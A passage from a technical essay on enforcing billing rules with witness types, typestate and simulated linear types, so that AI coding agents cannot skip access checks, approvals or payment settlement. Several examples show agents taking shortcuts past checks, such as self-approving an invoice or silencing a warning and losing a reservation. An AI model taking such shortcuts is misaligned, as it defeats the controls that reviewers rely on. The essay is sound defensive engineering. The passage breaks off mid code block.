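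The other repair keeps both arguments but gives them types that match only when the arguments belong together. *Ghosts of Departed Proofs* (Noonan, 2018) does this in Haskell by attaching a name to a value's type. The type `TenantId ~~ t` means "a tenant id with the name `t`". Names exist only during type checking, so they add no run-time overhead.

Noonan's first example is merging two sorted lists, which works only if both were sorted with the same comparison function. With ordinary types, a programmer can merge an ascending list with a descending one and get a wrong answer with no error. In Noonan's version, the type of a sorted list includes the name of the comparison function, and the merge function requires that name to be the same in both lists' types.

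This breaks down if callers can choose the names. Noonan gives the name "Simon" to both an ascending and a descending comparison, after which the merge compiles and produces 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1. So the library has to control them. Its function `name` takes a value and a piece of code that must work for any name whatsoever, and runs that code on the named value. The code can't assume anything about the name, and the type checker treats the names from two separate calls as different. For tenants, it would look like this:

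```haskell
checkAccess  :: UserId -> (TenantId ~~ t) -> IO (Maybe (TenantAccess t))
listInvoices :: TenantAccess t -> (TenantId ~~ t) -> IO [Invoice]

name tenantA $ \a ->
  name tenantB $ \b -> do
    result <- checkAccess user a
    case result of
      Just access -> listInvoices access b   -- error: the names differ
      Nothing     -> return []
```

Within each signature, every `t` must stand for the same name. `access` carries the name of `a`, so `listInvoices` rejects `b`.

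The type checker compares names, not ids, so it would reject the call even if `tenantA` and `tenantB` were the same tenant. Kiselyov and Shan, who had earlier used a similar technique to tie an array to the indexes within its bounds, describe a solution. The trusted code compares the two values at run time and, if they match, gives the second the same tag as the first.

Even people who like expressive types doubt whether names are worth the trouble. ploeh blog's *Modelling data relationships with F# types* (2025) translates the technique to F# but calls it "rather exotic" and favours returning an optional value in most codebases. When somebody on a Haskell mailing list (2022) raised Noonan's paper as an idea for Haskell's own compiler, the developer Richard Eisenberg, who had not tried the technique, replied that earlier attempts at more static checking in the compiler had taken a lot of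 effort for little benefit. For tenant access, reading the id from the witness prevents the same mistake with much less machinery. Names make more sense when the program has to keep the two values separate, as with an index and a large array.

### When access is revoked after the check

A witness records the result of a check at one moment. If an administrator removes the user from the tenant a second later, the `TenantAccess` value still exists, and every function that requires one still accepts it. This hardly matters in a request that takes a few milliseconds, but it matters more if an agent stores the witness in a login session or passes it to an export job that runs overnight. Such a job should store the user and tenant ids and repeat the check when it starts. A project can encourage this by giving `TenantAccess` no conversion to or from JSON, which also prevents anyone from forging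 a witness through deserialisation.

Noonan's names can also deal with staleness for data inside the program. Noonan found more than 2,000 places in Haskell's public package archive where programmers looked up a key in a map with a function that crashes if the key is missing. Presumably many of them knew the key was there but couldn't tell the compiler. In Noonan's library, a successful check returns a key whose type includes the name of the map's set of keys, and a lookup with that key can't fail.

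Inserting an entry changes the set of keys, so the library gives the updated map a new name, and evidence about the old map no longer applies to it. Because an insertion never removes a key, the library also supplies a function that converts the old evidence for use with the new map. A deletion could come without such a function, and programmers would then have to check their keys again.

This works because Haskell creates a new map for every change, and the type checker can give each new map a new name. A database can change without this program creating a new value to name. For example, an administrator working through another server can delete a membership while the types in this program stay the same.

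To narrow that gap, a project can tie the witness to a database transaction, a group of operations that the database treats as one unit:

```rust
pub struct TenantAccess<'tx> {
    user: UserId,
    tenant: TenantId,
    tx: &'tx Transaction,
}

pub fn check_access<'tx>(tx: &'tx Transaction, user: &UserId, tenant: &TenantId)
    -> Option<TenantAccess<'tx>> { /* ... */ }
```

`'tx` is a lifetime, Rust's label for the stretch of code in which a reference is valid. Because the witness contains a reference to the transaction, the compiler rejects any code that uses the witness after the transaction ends. `list_invoices` runs its query through that reference, so the check and the read always happen in the same transaction.

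Haskell programmers have long used a similar idea for memory. The function `runST` gives each computation its own region of memory, with a name that callers can't choose, and the compiler rejects code that uses a reference from one region in another. Kiselyov and Shan report that Takusen, a Haskell database library, uses their related technique to guarantee that every operation on a session gets a valid session handle.

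Running the check and the read in the same transaction isn't always enough. Under PostgreSQL's default settings, each query in a transaction reads the data committed before that query began, so an administrator can still revoke access between the two. The project also has to lock the membership record or choose a stricter setting that makes both queries use the same snapshot of the data. The type above doesn't record whether the project has done either.

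### Generating the types from rules

Shen-Backpressure (2026) is a tool that generates witness types from a list of rules, for use with coding agents. Developers write the rules once, in a language called Shen, and the tool translates them into Go or TypeScript. Its author, who posts as pyrex41, published it on GitHub and defended it in a long discussion on Hacker News.

As Bluish Coder's *Defining types in Shen* (2019) explains, programmers define types in Shen with sequent calculus, a notation from logic. A rule has its premises above a line and its conclusion below. In simplified form, the rule for tenant access might read:

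```text
User : authenticated-user      Tenant : tenant-id      Member = true
--------------------------------------------------------------------
               [User, Tenant, Member] : tenant-access
```

If `User` is an authenticated user, `Tenant` is a tenant id and `Member` is true, then together they count as tenant access. Another rule defines an authenticated user, starting from a JSON web token (JWT), the signed text that a browser sends to show who has logged in. The rules form a chain, as `LoggedInUser` and `TenantAccess` do in the Rust version.

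A generator called shengen turns each rule into a guard type, a witness type whose constructor requires the rule's premises. An agent's work then has to pass several gates:

- Shen checks that the rules are consistent with one another.
- The Go or TypeScript compiler checks that the agent's code respects the guard types.
- An audit fails the build if anyone has edited the generated code by hand so that it no longer matches the rules.

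When a gate fails, the agent receives the error and tries again. The author credits this idea of "backpressure" to the programmer Geoff Huntley.

In the discussion, a user called singron, who had used guard types heavily, criticised the approach and asked why anyone would generate them. In the published example, the rule for a JWT checked only that the text was not empty, and didn't check the signature or expiry date. Worse, the constructor for tenant access took the result of the membership check as an argument, so an agent could pass `true` and create a supposed proof of access to anything. In singron's own projects, the constructor is called `newUnverified`, and reviewers scrutinise every call to it.

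The author conceded the point about the example and replied that the trust "has to live somewhere" in either design. To harden the tool's version, a project would hide the generated constructors and export only a function such as `CheckTenantAccess`, which queries the database itself. The guard type needs this fix to meet Crichton's first condition. The fix also seems safer than singron's convention when agents write most of the code, because the compiler blocks the wrong call and reviewers don't have to spot it.

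The author admitted that generating the types with the tool adds "not much" to a project written only in Rust with a handful of invariants. The case for it is stronger when a Go server and a TypeScript website share the same rules, because the tool generates both versions from one set of rules and the build detects any drift between them. The author also thinks the rules are easier to review than the generated code and make a better prompt for an agent than an English description, but no measurements support either claim.

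Other users asked why a team wouldn't move to a language with richer types. Liquid Haskell lets programmers attach logical conditions to types, and in Lean a function's type can require both a result and a proof that the result is correct. One user, ianhorn, works with agents in Lean this way and finds it much less frustrating, because code that doesn't do what the type requires won't compile. But ianhorn also has a lot of Rust code with outside dependencies, would hate to give it up, and hasn't found a way to combine the two. The author is aiming at teams in that position, which want to keep their current language.

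Even those teams get uneven protection. Go creates a default value for any type on request, so the line `var access guards.TenantAccess` compiles anywhere and produces a witness without running any check. The damage depends on which of the repairs above the team chose. If the function that lists invoices reads the tenant id from the witness, it gets an empty id and should find nothing. If it takes the id as a separate argument, a caller with an empty witness can list any tenant's invoices.

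The tool does not verify the whole program because, according to its author, full verification takes much more effort and is worthwhile in fewer cases. The rules are rigorous, but the code around them is ordinary code, which can crash, contain unrelated bugs or get a wrong result from a database query. The author therefore claims only that the rules are "practically impossible to accidentally bypass, not categorically impossible to bypass".

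The argument that proofs cost too much may not hold for long. Kleppmann (2025) agrees in *Prediction* that for most systems the proofs have cost more than the bugs they would prevent, and guesses that only a few hundred people in the world know how to write them. But language models are getting good at writing proofs, and Kleppmann expects this to bring formal verification into the mainstream. If proofs become easy to write, a team could verify much more of its code. Somebody would still have to define membership, and as another user in the discussion noted, the compiler enforces what programmers encoded even when they meant something else. A proof about the code also can't show that the membership table is up to date.

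Guard types can also work with run-time checks. Many companies keep their access rules in a policy engine such as Open Policy Agent, which a program queries as it runs. An agent can leave out that query, just as it can leave out the call to `is_member`. If the witness's constructor makes the query, every path to the invoices has to go through the policy engine.

### The trusted module

In every version of the pattern, people have to review the trusted module. Kiselyov and Shan call this module a "kernel of trust" and trace the idea to the early 1970s, when Robin Milner designed LCF, a program for constructing proofs. Only a small kernel in LCF could create a value of the type "theorem", so users could write any other code they liked without producing a false theorem.

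The trusted module can be much simpler than the code that depends on it. In the most complex example that Kiselyov and Shan give, a text-search algorithm, the application code updates data in place and loops in complicated ways, while the trusted module only adds, subtracts and compares numbers. They concede that such a module is harder to trust than a type system that experts have verified once, because every application needs a module of its own, which keeps changing. They offer "only optimistic speculations" on that problem.

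Noonan suggests dividing the trusted code again, into a small module of basic assumptions, which people audit carefully, and a larger module containing only facts that the type checker can derive from them. The library's author can also verify the assumptions with a tool such as Liquid Haskell, while everyone else writes ordinary Haskell. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, these assumptions would be a sensible place to start using them.

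In the billing service, reviewers have to read `check_access`, the database query behind `is_member`, and any other function that returns a `TenantAccess`. They also have to read the functions that query the invoices table, to check that each one requires a witness and filters by the tenant inside it. The endpoints, spreadsheets and reports that agents build on top of these need much less scrutiny, at least for rule 2.

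A small edit to the trusted module can undo all of this. Suppose a developer asks an agent to let support staff see a customer's invoices, and the agent changes the condition in `check_access` to `is_member(user, tenant) || is_support(user)`. Every caller still compiles, and every support employee can now read, export and perhaps pay the invoices of every tenant. A separate `SupportAccess` witness, accepted only by the functions that support staff need, would have limited their new access to those functions. The compiler accepts either design, so a reviewer has to catch the overly broad access.

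## Typestate: operations available only in the right state

Typestate makes an object's current state part of its type, so that only the operations valid in that state compile. A `TenantAccess` value never changes after the program creates it, but an invoice starts as a draft, then somebody approves it and the service pays it. Rule 3 allows payment only after approval, so the compiler needs the invoice's current state to enforce it.

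### Where the idea comes from

*Typestate* (Strom and Yemini, 1986) describes typestate as a refinement of type. An object's type determines which operations a program may ever perform on it, while its typestate determines which of those operations are allowed at a particular point in the program. The technique catches code that looks legal but has no defined meaning, such as reading a variable before it has a value or following a pointer to memory the program has already freed.

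Three years earlier, Strom's *Mechanisms for Compile-Time Enforcement of Security* had presented the idea as part of NIL, an IBM language for communications software. NIL programs exchange messages, and for a message with two fields, the compiler distinguishes five states: no message yet, an empty message, only the first field filled, only the second filled, and both filled. A program may send the message only when both fields are filled. The compiler tracks the state of every variable statement by statement. If the two branches of an `if` leave a message in different states, the compiler rejects the program.

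This bookkeeping fails if an object has a second name that the compiler does not track, which is called aliasing. Suppose the variables `a` and `b` refer to the same approved invoice, and some code withdraws the approval through `a`. The compiler updates its record for `a` but still treats `b` as approved, so the program can pay the invoice through `b`. Fähndrich and Leino (2003) name aliasing in *Heap Monotonic Typestates* as a technical reason why mainstream languages had not adopted typestate.

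NIL avoided the problem by hiding pointers from programmers, so no two message variables could refer to the same data. Sending a message was also "destructive": the sender lost access to it. Strom preferred this to copying each message, which would be slow, or sharing it, which might lead both sides to discard the same message.

Early versions of Rust had typestate built in. A programmer could attach a condition such as `is_open` to a file's type, and closing the file removed the condition. *Typestate Is Dead, Long Live Typestate!* (Walton, 2012) explains that Rust dropped the feature partly because few people used it and partly because changing a variable's type in place caused trouble. For example, if a loop closes a file at the end of its body, a line earlier in the body handles an open file on the first pass and a closed one on the second, and may have to call a different method each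 time.

By then Rust had moves, which resemble NIL's destructive send. When a program passes a value to a function that takes ownership of it, the compiler rejects any later use of the old variable. Walton shows that programmers can rebuild most of typestate from moves and private fields.

### Draft, approved and paid invoices in Rust

```rust
mod invoices {
    pub struct Draft;
    pub struct Approved;
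    pub struct Paid;

    pub struct Invoice<State> {
        id: InvoiceId,               // all fields are private
        total: Cents,
        state: PhantomData<State>,
    }

    impl Invoice<Draft> {
        pub fn set_total(&mut self, total: Cents) { self.total = total; }
        pub fn approve(self, approver: &UserId) -> Invoice<Approved> { /* ... */ }
    }

    impl Invoice<Approved> {
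        pub fn pay(self) -> Invoice<Paid> { /* ... */ }
    }

    impl<State> Invoice<State> {
        pub fn total(&self) -> Cents { self.total }
    }
}
```

`Invoice` is a generic type, and `State` is a placeholder for `Draft`, `Approved` or `Paid`. The `PhantomData` field takes up no memory and is there only because Rust rejects a placeholder that no field uses. Each `impl` block defines the methods for one state, except the last, which applies to every state. A method that takes `self` without an `&` consumes the invoice.

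A project can also declare three unrelated types, such as `DraftInvoice`, `ApprovedInvoice` and `PaidInvoice`. The Rust Book's *Implementing an Object-Oriented Design Pattern* does this for blog posts, where a draft has no method for reading its content, so no code can display it by accident. Separate types make it easy to store data that exists only in some states, such as the approver's id, but the generic version avoids repeating the shared fields and methods.

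Suppose a developer asks an agent for a "pay now" button on new invoices, and the agent calls `pay` on a draft:

```text
error[E0599]: no method named `pay` found for struct `Invoice<Draft>` in the current scope
    invoice.pay()
            ^^^ method not found in `Invoice<Draft>`
    = note: the method was found for
            - `Invoice<Approved>`
```

The note gives the state the agent needs. With three separate types, the error would lack this hint, because the compiler treats `DraftInvoice` and `ApprovedInvoice` as unrelated. The Rust Book also has a version that keeps the state in a private field and checks it at run time. In that version, approving a post before anyone has requested a review does nothing, so an agent that makes this mistake gets no error.

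The shortest repair for the agent is `invoice.approve(&user).pay()`, which compiles and approves the invoice without asking anyone. `approve` should therefore require a witness, say `Approval`, that only the code behind the Approve button can create. The witness should contain the id and total of the invoice that the person saw, and `approve` must compare them with those of the invoice it is approving. The function that sends the bank transfer also has to be private to the module, or an agent could call it directly and ignore the invoice's state.

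### Why each transition consumes the old value

If `approve` only borrowed the draft, the program would end up with a draft and an approved version of the same invoice. After somebody had approved $500, other code could raise the draft's total to $50,000 and save it. Because `approve` takes the draft away, that code doesn't compile. The same mechanism stops an agent's retry code from paying twice:

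```rust
let paid = invoice.pay();
let retried = invoice.pay();
// error[E0382]: use of moved value: `invoice`
```

This protection works only if the type can't be copied, as Walton also stresses. Rust's error message for using a moved value sometimes includes a suggestion to clone it. If an agent follows that suggestion and makes `Invoice` cloneable, it can clone an approved invoice and pay both copies.

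A real `pay` can also fail. If the bank refuses the transfer and `pay` returns only an error, the caller has lost the invoice and must load it again. To avoid this, `pay` can return the approved invoice with the error. In an example by Crichton, reading from a file consumes it and returns either a file that the program can keep reading or one that has reached its end. The caller has to handle both cases.

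A timeout needs more care, because the bank may already have moved the money. Returning an `Invoice<Approved>` would allow a second payment. It would be safer to return an invoice in another state, say `PaymentUnclear`, which has no `pay` method, and keep it there until somebody has checked with the bank.

Consuming a value stops the program from using it twice but doesn't require the program to use it at all. The program can still drop an approved invoice without paying it. That matters little in this example, but dropping a reserved card payment would matter a good deal.

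### In TypeScript, the old reference still works

TypeScript can express the same three states with a tag in the type:

```ts
type Invoice<State> = { id: InvoiceId; total: number; readonly __state: State };

declare function approve(invoice: Invoice<"draft">, approval: Approval): Invoice<"approved">;
declare function pay(invoice: Invoice<"approved">): Invoice<"paid">;

pay(draft); // error: "draft" is not assignable to "approved"

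const approved = approve(draft, approval);
draft.total = 50_000; // compiles
pay(approved);
pay(approved);        // compiles
```

The TypeScript compiler still rejects code that pays a draft. But TypeScript has no moves, so `draft` and `approved` both stay usable. If `approve` returns the same object under a new type, changing the draft's total also changes the approved invoice. A project can prevent this by having `approve` return a copy. Copying doesn't prevent a second call to `pay`, so `pay` must check at run time whether the service has already paid the invoice. Java, C#, Go and Python don't have moves either, so they have the same problems.

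Fähndrich and Leino describe states that are safe even with aliasing because nothing can undo them. Their example is a compiler that stores a program as a tree and adds type information to it in a later phase. Other data structures keep pointers to the finished tree, and the types of those pointers would be wrong if a function could erase the added information. Since no function can, an old pointer's type may not reflect the latest information, but everything it guarantees remains true.

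Part of rule 3 fits this description. If the project never withdraws approvals and nobody can edit an approved invoice, "somebody approved this invoice" stays true, and an old reference with that type does no harm. "Nobody has paid this invoice yet" stops being true at the first payment. TypeScript's types can therefore enforce approval before payment, but they can't prevent a double payment.

### An invoice that comes from a database

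Tutorials on typestate usually create an object and take it through all its states in a few lines. A billing service rarely works like that, since days may pass between the draft, the approval and the payment. Each web request loads the invoice from the database, and the compiler can't know what status it will find there. The loading function therefore returns an enumeration, and the program has to branch:

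```rust
pub enum AnyInvoice {
    Draft(Invoice<Draft>),
    Approved(Invoice<Approved>),
    Paid(Invoice<Paid>),
}

match load_invoice(&access, &invoice_id)? {
    AnyInvoice::Approved(invoice) => { invoice.pay(); }
    AnyInvoice::Draft(_) => return Err(Error::NotApproved),
    AnyInvoice::Paid(_) => return Err(Error::AlreadyPaid),
}
```

Inside each branch, the compiler can again determine the state. NIL already worked this way in 1983. If a value could take several forms, the program had to use a `select` statement to check the value's current form, and could read that form's fields only inside the matching branch.

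The `match` is a run-time check, and the types ensure that an agent can't leave it out. Used like this, `Invoice<Approved>` works much like a witness, and `load_invoice` belongs to the trusted module. If `load_invoice` treats an unfamiliar status as approved, the compiler won't report an error. As with `TenantAccess`, the project must also prevent automatic deserialisation of `Invoice`.

There is a more serious gap when two requests load the same approved invoice at the same moment. Each gets its own `Invoice<Approved>`, and each may call `pay` once. Rust's moves limit what a program can do with one value, but not how often it loads a row. This is the aliasing problem again, with the database row as the shared object. To close the gap, `pay` has to claim the invoice before it contacts the bank:

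```sql
UPDATE invoices SET status = 'paying'
WHERE id = 17 AND status = 'approved';
```

If this changes no row, another request has already claimed the invoice or somebody has withdrawn the approval, and `pay` must stop. The status "paying" then needs a case in `AnyInvoice` too.

### When the states multiply

Draft, approved and paid are sequential states. Suppose the service must also track whether the supplier disputes an invoice, whether the accounting system has received it and whether somebody has archived it. Together with approval, these make four independent yes/no properties, which give 2⁴ = 16 possible states. States multiply the same way in the NIL message, whose two fields give four combinations, plus one state for no message.

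With a separate type for every combination, the project needs 16 types. It also needs an `archive` method on each of the eight types for invoices that are not yet archived, and the same goes for the other three properties. That makes 4 × 8 = 32 methods just to switch properties on. In general, n properties need n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ of them. Giving each property its own type parameter helps:

```rust
impl<Export, Archive> Invoice<Approved, Undisputed, Export, Archive> {
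    pub fn pay(self) -> PaidInvoice { /* ... */ }
}
```

This one `pay` method covers all four combinations of the export and archive properties.

| Yes/no properties | Possible states | Methods to switch properties on, with one type per state | The same, with type parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 32 | 4 |

However, a loaded invoice can still be in any of the 16 states, so the enumeration needs 16 cases. Every function that only passes an invoice along has to list all four parameters, and adding a fifth property means editing all those signatures. Microsoft's *The Newtype and Type-State Patterns*, a chapter of a Rust course, calls this "generic parameter explosion" and shows how to bundle several parameters into one with a config trait. This shortens the signatures but doesn't reduce the number of states. Complicated types may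 also be harder for agents to work with.

It is usually better to put only the property that guards a dangerous operation into the type. In the billing service that property is approval, while "archived" and "exported" can be ordinary boolean fields. `pay` can check for a dispute at run time, which it should do anyway because a supplier may raise one at any moment. If the properties aren't independent, for example because nobody can export a draft, an enumeration of the states that occur may be short enough to use instead.

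Lists cause trouble even with three states. A page that shows all of a tenant's invoices can't keep them in a list of `Invoice<Draft>`, so it needs a list of `AnyInvoice` and a `match` wherever the state matters. A mixed list can also hold boxed trait objects, whose methods are known at compile time but whose exact types aren't. Depth-First's *Using the Typestate Pattern with Rust Traits* (2023) calls this a dead end, because a transition has to take the old value apart and the box prevents it. The Rust Book does consume a boxed state, using a special form of `self`, but its transitions return another box, so the compiler can no longer distinguish a draft from an approved post.

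Duarte and Ravara (2021) point out in *Retrofitting Typestates into Rust* that loops also need the enumeration, because a Rust variable can't change its type from one pass to the next. Their macro (code that generates other code) produces the enumeration and most of the repetitive declarations from a short list of states and transitions. It also reports any state that the program can never reach, or that can never lead to an end state. Handwritten typestate lacks this check, so if an agent adds a `Disputed` state and forgets to write a transition out of it, the code still compiles, but disputed invoices can't leave that state.

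### Proposed and approved writes

Invoices are a traditional use of typestate, but the pattern also works for the actions of AI agents themselves. In *Can Rust Make Unsafe AI Agent Actions Unrepresentable?*, Alger (2026) considers an agent that can save information to permanent memory. In the ordinary design, the function `validate` checks a write and `persist` saves it, but `persist` still works if `validate` was never called. One of Alger's sample entries, which states that refunds under $100 need no manager approval, shows why skipping validation matters.

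In Alger's version, the agent produces a `ProposedWrite`, but `persist` accepts only an `AdmittedWrite`. Code outside the trusted module can get an `AdmittedWrite` only by passing the proposal to `evaluate`, which consumes it and returns either an `AdmittedWrite` or a rejection. When Alger passes a proposal straight to `persist`, the compiler reports "expected `AdmittedWrite`, found `ProposedWrite`".

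The agent in this example produces data at runtime, and the types constrain the code that handles that data. They would equally constrain a coding agent that later edits this code and tries to save a proposal directly.

A proposal may also include a false claim about its source, such as "internal policy". Alger therefore adds a `WitnessedWrite` between the other two types. The program must obtain evidence about the source from outside the agent to create one. `evaluate` accepts only witnessed writes.

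Alger acknowledges that, as with any witness, Rust will enforce a wrong policy, and an `AdmittedWrite` doesn't expire when the person authorized to approve it leaves the company. The post shows that the compiler rejects the shortcut, but it has no data on how often developers or agents would have taken it.

### When an enumeration or a run-time check is better

*Typestate and Advanced Type System Patterns*, a chapter of an online Rust book, recommends typestate when there are few states in a clear order, when a wrong transition would cause a security hole or corrupt data, and when the types stay within one part of the program. It recommends an enumeration when there are many states, when the program stores objects in different states together, or when the state comes from a database or another outside source. These are one programmer's rules of thumb, but the difficulties with databases and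 lists support them.

Typestate best suits objects that stay in memory for their whole lifetime. In Mozilla's push notification service, for example, a connection starts as an `UnidentifiedClient` and becomes a `WebPushClient` once it has sent a valid greeting. If something goes wrong before the greeting, the service can just disconnect. After the greeting, it must first deliver the remaining notifications, using a method that exists only on `WebPushClient`. The serde library also uses typestate, according to Google's *Typestate Pattern* (2025), to ensure that the data it writes has a valid structure, so a program can't, for instance, finish the output in the middle of a record.

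Invoices meet only some of these conditions. They have few states and a wrong payment is costly, but their status comes from a database. According to the chapter, many systems combine the two techniques. The billing service could do the same, using `AnyInvoice` to load and list invoices and `Invoice<Approved>` in the functions that move money.

If `pay` is the only function that requires an approved invoice, a run-time check may be enough. The database update inside `pay` that prevents double payments also rejects drafts, and callers can't skip it. If an agent forgets about drafts, the types produce an error when it compiles the code, while the run-time check fails only when somebody tries to pay one. The types are more valuable when several functions require approval, such as those that schedule a transfer, add an invoice to a batch payment or promise a supplier a payment date, because each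 would otherwise need its own check.

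## Simulating linear types so that obligations are not forgotten

Rule 4 requires the billing service to capture or release every reserved payment exactly once. If `capture` and `release` both consume the reservation, as `pay` consumes an invoice, Rust rejects code that settles the reservation twice. But Rust accepts code that never settles it, and the agent broke rule 4 by writing such code in the first version of the service.

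### How often a program may use a value

A type system can forbid a program to use a value more than once, to leave it unused, or both. That gives four kinds of type:

| | Any number of uses | At most one use |
|---|---|---|
| The program may ignore the value | Unrestricted: an invoice's total | Affine: an approved invoice, which the service may pay once or leave unpaid |
| The program must use the value | Relevant: an error from the bank, which the code must handle but may both log and display | Linear: a reserved payment |

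Linear types come from linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987. In an ordinary proof, a premise can be used any number of times or not at all, but in linear logic it must be used exactly once. A premise is used up like money. Somebody with $2 can buy a $2 coffee or a $2 tea, but not both. Affine logic requires each premise to be used at most once, and relevant logic requires it to be used at least once.

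Tweag (2017), a software company that worked on linear types for Haskell, explains the two halves of linearity with manually managed memory. "At least once" ensures that the program eventually frees the memory, and "at most once" prevents it from freeing the memory twice or reading it afterwards. Rust's types are affine, so they guarantee only "at most once".

Forgotten obligations can be hard to notice. *Linear Types in Vale and Mojo* (Ovadia, 2024) shows a C++ loop that should start ten threads in parallel. The programmer forgets to add each thread to a list, so C++ destroys the thread at the end of the iteration. The destructor waits for the thread to finish, so the ten threads run one after another. The results are still correct, and the only symptom is a slow program.

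### How the billing service loses a reservation

A first Rust version of the card payment might look like this:

```rust
mod payments {
    pub struct Reservation { id: ReservationId, amount: Cents } // private fields

    pub fn reserve(invoice: &Invoice<Approved>) -> Result<Reservation, Error> { /* ... */ }

    impl Reservation {
        pub fn capture(self) -> Result<(), Error> { /* ... */ }
        pub fn release(self) -> Result<(), Error> { /* ... */ }
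    }
}

let reservation = reserve(&invoice)?;
send_receipt(&invoice)?;
reservation.capture()?;
```

If `send_receipt` fails, the `?` after it immediately returns the error to the caller. The function then ends before its last line, and Rust drops the reservation. The code compiles, but the customer's money stays on hold.

An obvious remedy is to give `Reservation` a destructor, code that Rust runs when it drops a value, and have it release the money. This is much better than leaving the money on hold. But if an agent forgets to call `capture` on the normal path, the service now releases the money for every payment instead of collecting it, and the compiler still reports nothing. A destructor also can't return an error when the bank refuses the release. In *Ada does this too*, a discussion on the news site LWN, NYKevin (2025) points to the same weakness in Rust's `File` type, which closes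 itself when dropped and ignores any error.

### A compile-time warning and a run-time alarm

Rust's `must_use` attribute is the cheapest way to catch a forgotten reservation:

```rust
#[must_use = "call capture() or release()"]
pub struct Reservation { /* ... */ }

reserve(&invoice)?;          // warning: unused `Reservation` that must be used
let _ = reserve(&invoice)?;  // no warning
```

The warning appears at compile time and includes the custom message with instructions for the agent, and a project can turn it into an error. However, Rust's *must_use* documentation describes the attribute as "a warning tool, not a type-system rule". Almost anything counts as use, including storing the reservation in a variable or passing it to `drop`. The compiler's help text suggests `let _ = ...` to ignore the value, so an agent that follows this advice silences the warning and loses the reservation.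 Clippy, a tool with extra checks for Rust code, can report that line, but only if the project enables the check.

The warning also doesn't follow a reservation into every other type. The compiler's source file *must_use.rs* shows that the check looks inside boxes, tuples and arrays, but for most other types it uses only the type's own attributes. If an agent puts the reservation in a `Checkout` struct and a caller ignores the `Checkout`, the compiler warns only if `Checkout` is marked too. More importantly, `must_use` doesn't catch the bug above, because the last line uses the reservation and the check doesn't account for the function returning earlier.

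A drop bomb does catch that case, but only at run time. It is a destructor that panics, meaning that it stops the current thread with an error, if the program drops a reservation without settling it:

```rust
impl Drop for Reservation {
    fn drop(&mut self) {
        if !self.settled && !std::thread::panicking() {
            panic!("reservation {} was neither captured nor released", self.id);
        }
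    }
}
```

`capture` and `release` set the new field `settled`, which stops the destructor from panicking. The call to `panicking` is necessary because Rust aborts the process if a destructor panics while the thread is already panicking.

An agent gets this error only if a test drops the reservation. The typical small test, in which the receipt sends successfully, still passes. In production, the bomb panics after the bank has reserved the money, and the panic doesn't release it. A log entry with the reservation's id would be more useful there. GenSpectrum's *linear.rs*, a file from a set of benchmarking tools, does roughly this. Its bomb panics in debug builds and, depending on a setting, only logs a warning in release builds.

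A program can also bypass the bomb with `mem::forget`, a standard function that discards a value without running its destructor. GenSpectrum's library defuses its own bombs through a separate method, `bury`, which only the module that declares the type can use, so any `mem::forget` elsewhere in the code is worth a reviewer's attention.

### Making the build fail

Jack Wrenn, a Rust programmer, found a way to move the alarm to compile time. geo-ant (2024), in *Cursed Linear Types In Rust*, builds on it to create a wrapper called `UseOnce`. Its core is a destructor that contains a panic in a `const` block, which is code that the compiler runs during the build:

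```rust
impl<T> Drop for UseOnce<T> {
    fn drop(&mut self) {
        const { panic!("capture or release this value") }
    }
}
```

`UseOnce` is generic, so the compiler generates this destructor for a particular `T` only if some code needs it. The method `consume` hands over the value without needing the destructor, so if every `UseOnce` value reaches `consume`, the compiler never generates the destructor and the build succeeds. If the program might drop one, the compiler generates the destructor, runs the `const` block and stops with an error.

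Unfortunately, the compiler also generates the destructor for correct programs. In geo-ant's example, calling an empty function between creating the value and consuming it breaks the build. In principle any function can panic, and Rust then drops the caller's values as it unwinds the stack, so the compiler generates a destructor for that case. In the billing service, `send_receipt` comes between `reserve` and `capture`, so even code that handles its errors correctly would not build.

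GenSpectrum tried the trick before turning to a run-time bomb and concluded that it "does not work in practice". One obstacle was that a function couldn't return the protected value inside a `Result`, as `reserve` does. NYKevin calls the trick "entirely too brittle" and notes that Rust allows a `const` block to fail the build even in code that never runs.

The trick would suit agents badly even if it were reliable. The error appears under `cargo build` but not under `cargo check`, the faster command that agents and people often use to look for mistakes. The error also points to the destructor and a file in the standard library. In geo-ant's example, it doesn't show the line that fails to consume the value, so an agent would have to find that line itself.

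A variant moves the error to link time, the last step of the build. The destructor calls an external function that doesn't exist, and linking fails if the call remains after the compiler has removed unnecessary code. This fixes the example with the empty function. It probably wouldn't help with `send_receipt`, because the compiler can't easily prove that code that contacts a mail server never panics. The error message is also worse, since it only reports a missing function.

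### A callback that must return a settlement

The remaining technique turns the problem round. The trusted module keeps control of the reserved money and calls the agent's code, which has to return proof of a decision. Only `capture` and `release` can create that proof, so it is a kind of witness. The type is called `Settlement` here, to keep it apart from the receipt that the service sends to customers:

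```rust
mod payments {
    type Tag<'id> = PhantomData<fn(&'id ()) -> &'id ()>;

    pub struct Reservation<'id> { tag: Tag<'id> }                 // private fields
    pub struct Settlement<'id> { capture: bool, tag: Tag<'id> }

    impl<'id> Reservation<'id> {
        pub fn capture(self) -> Settlement<'id> {
            Settlement { capture: true, tag: self.tag }
        }
        pub fn release(self) -> Settlement<'id> {
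            Settlement { capture: false, tag: self.tag }
        }
    }

    pub fn with_reservation<F>(invoice: &Invoice<Approved>, work: F) -> Result<(), Error>
    where
        F: for<'id> FnOnce(Reservation<'id>) -> Settlement<'id>,
    {
        let hold = Hold::reserve(invoice)?; // private; its destructor releases the money
        let settlement = work(Reservation { tag: PhantomData });
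        if settlement.capture { hold.capture() } else { hold.release() }
    }
}
```

`with_reservation` reserves the amount with the bank and keeps the result in `hold`, a private value that the callback never receives. The callback gets a `Reservation`, which is only a token, and exchanges it for a `Settlement`. After the callback returns, `with_reservation` captures or releases the money through the bank.

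The lifetime `'id` ties the settlement to its reservation. `for<'id>` gives each call its own lifetime, much as Noonan's library gives each value its own name. If an agent pays two invoices in nested callbacks and returns the first reservation's settlement from the inner callback, the code doesn't compile. Without `'id`, it would compile, and the service might capture the payment it meant to release. `'id` also prevents the callback from storing the reservation in an outer variable.

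Rust's standard library went through a similar change. An early function for starting threads returned a guard whose destructor waited for the thread to finish. In 2015 Rust's developers found that this was unsafe, because a program could leak the guard and the thread might go on using memory that was no longer valid. They removed the function. In 2022 they added a replacement, `thread::scope`, which takes a callback and does the waiting itself. withoutboats writes in *Changing the rules of Rust* that code can guarantee a destructor runs by using a closure instead of giving up ownership of the object.

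### Early returns, panics, leaks and cancelled tasks

If the agent writes the same three lines as before, the early return now causes a compile error:

```rust
with_reservation(&invoice, |reservation| {
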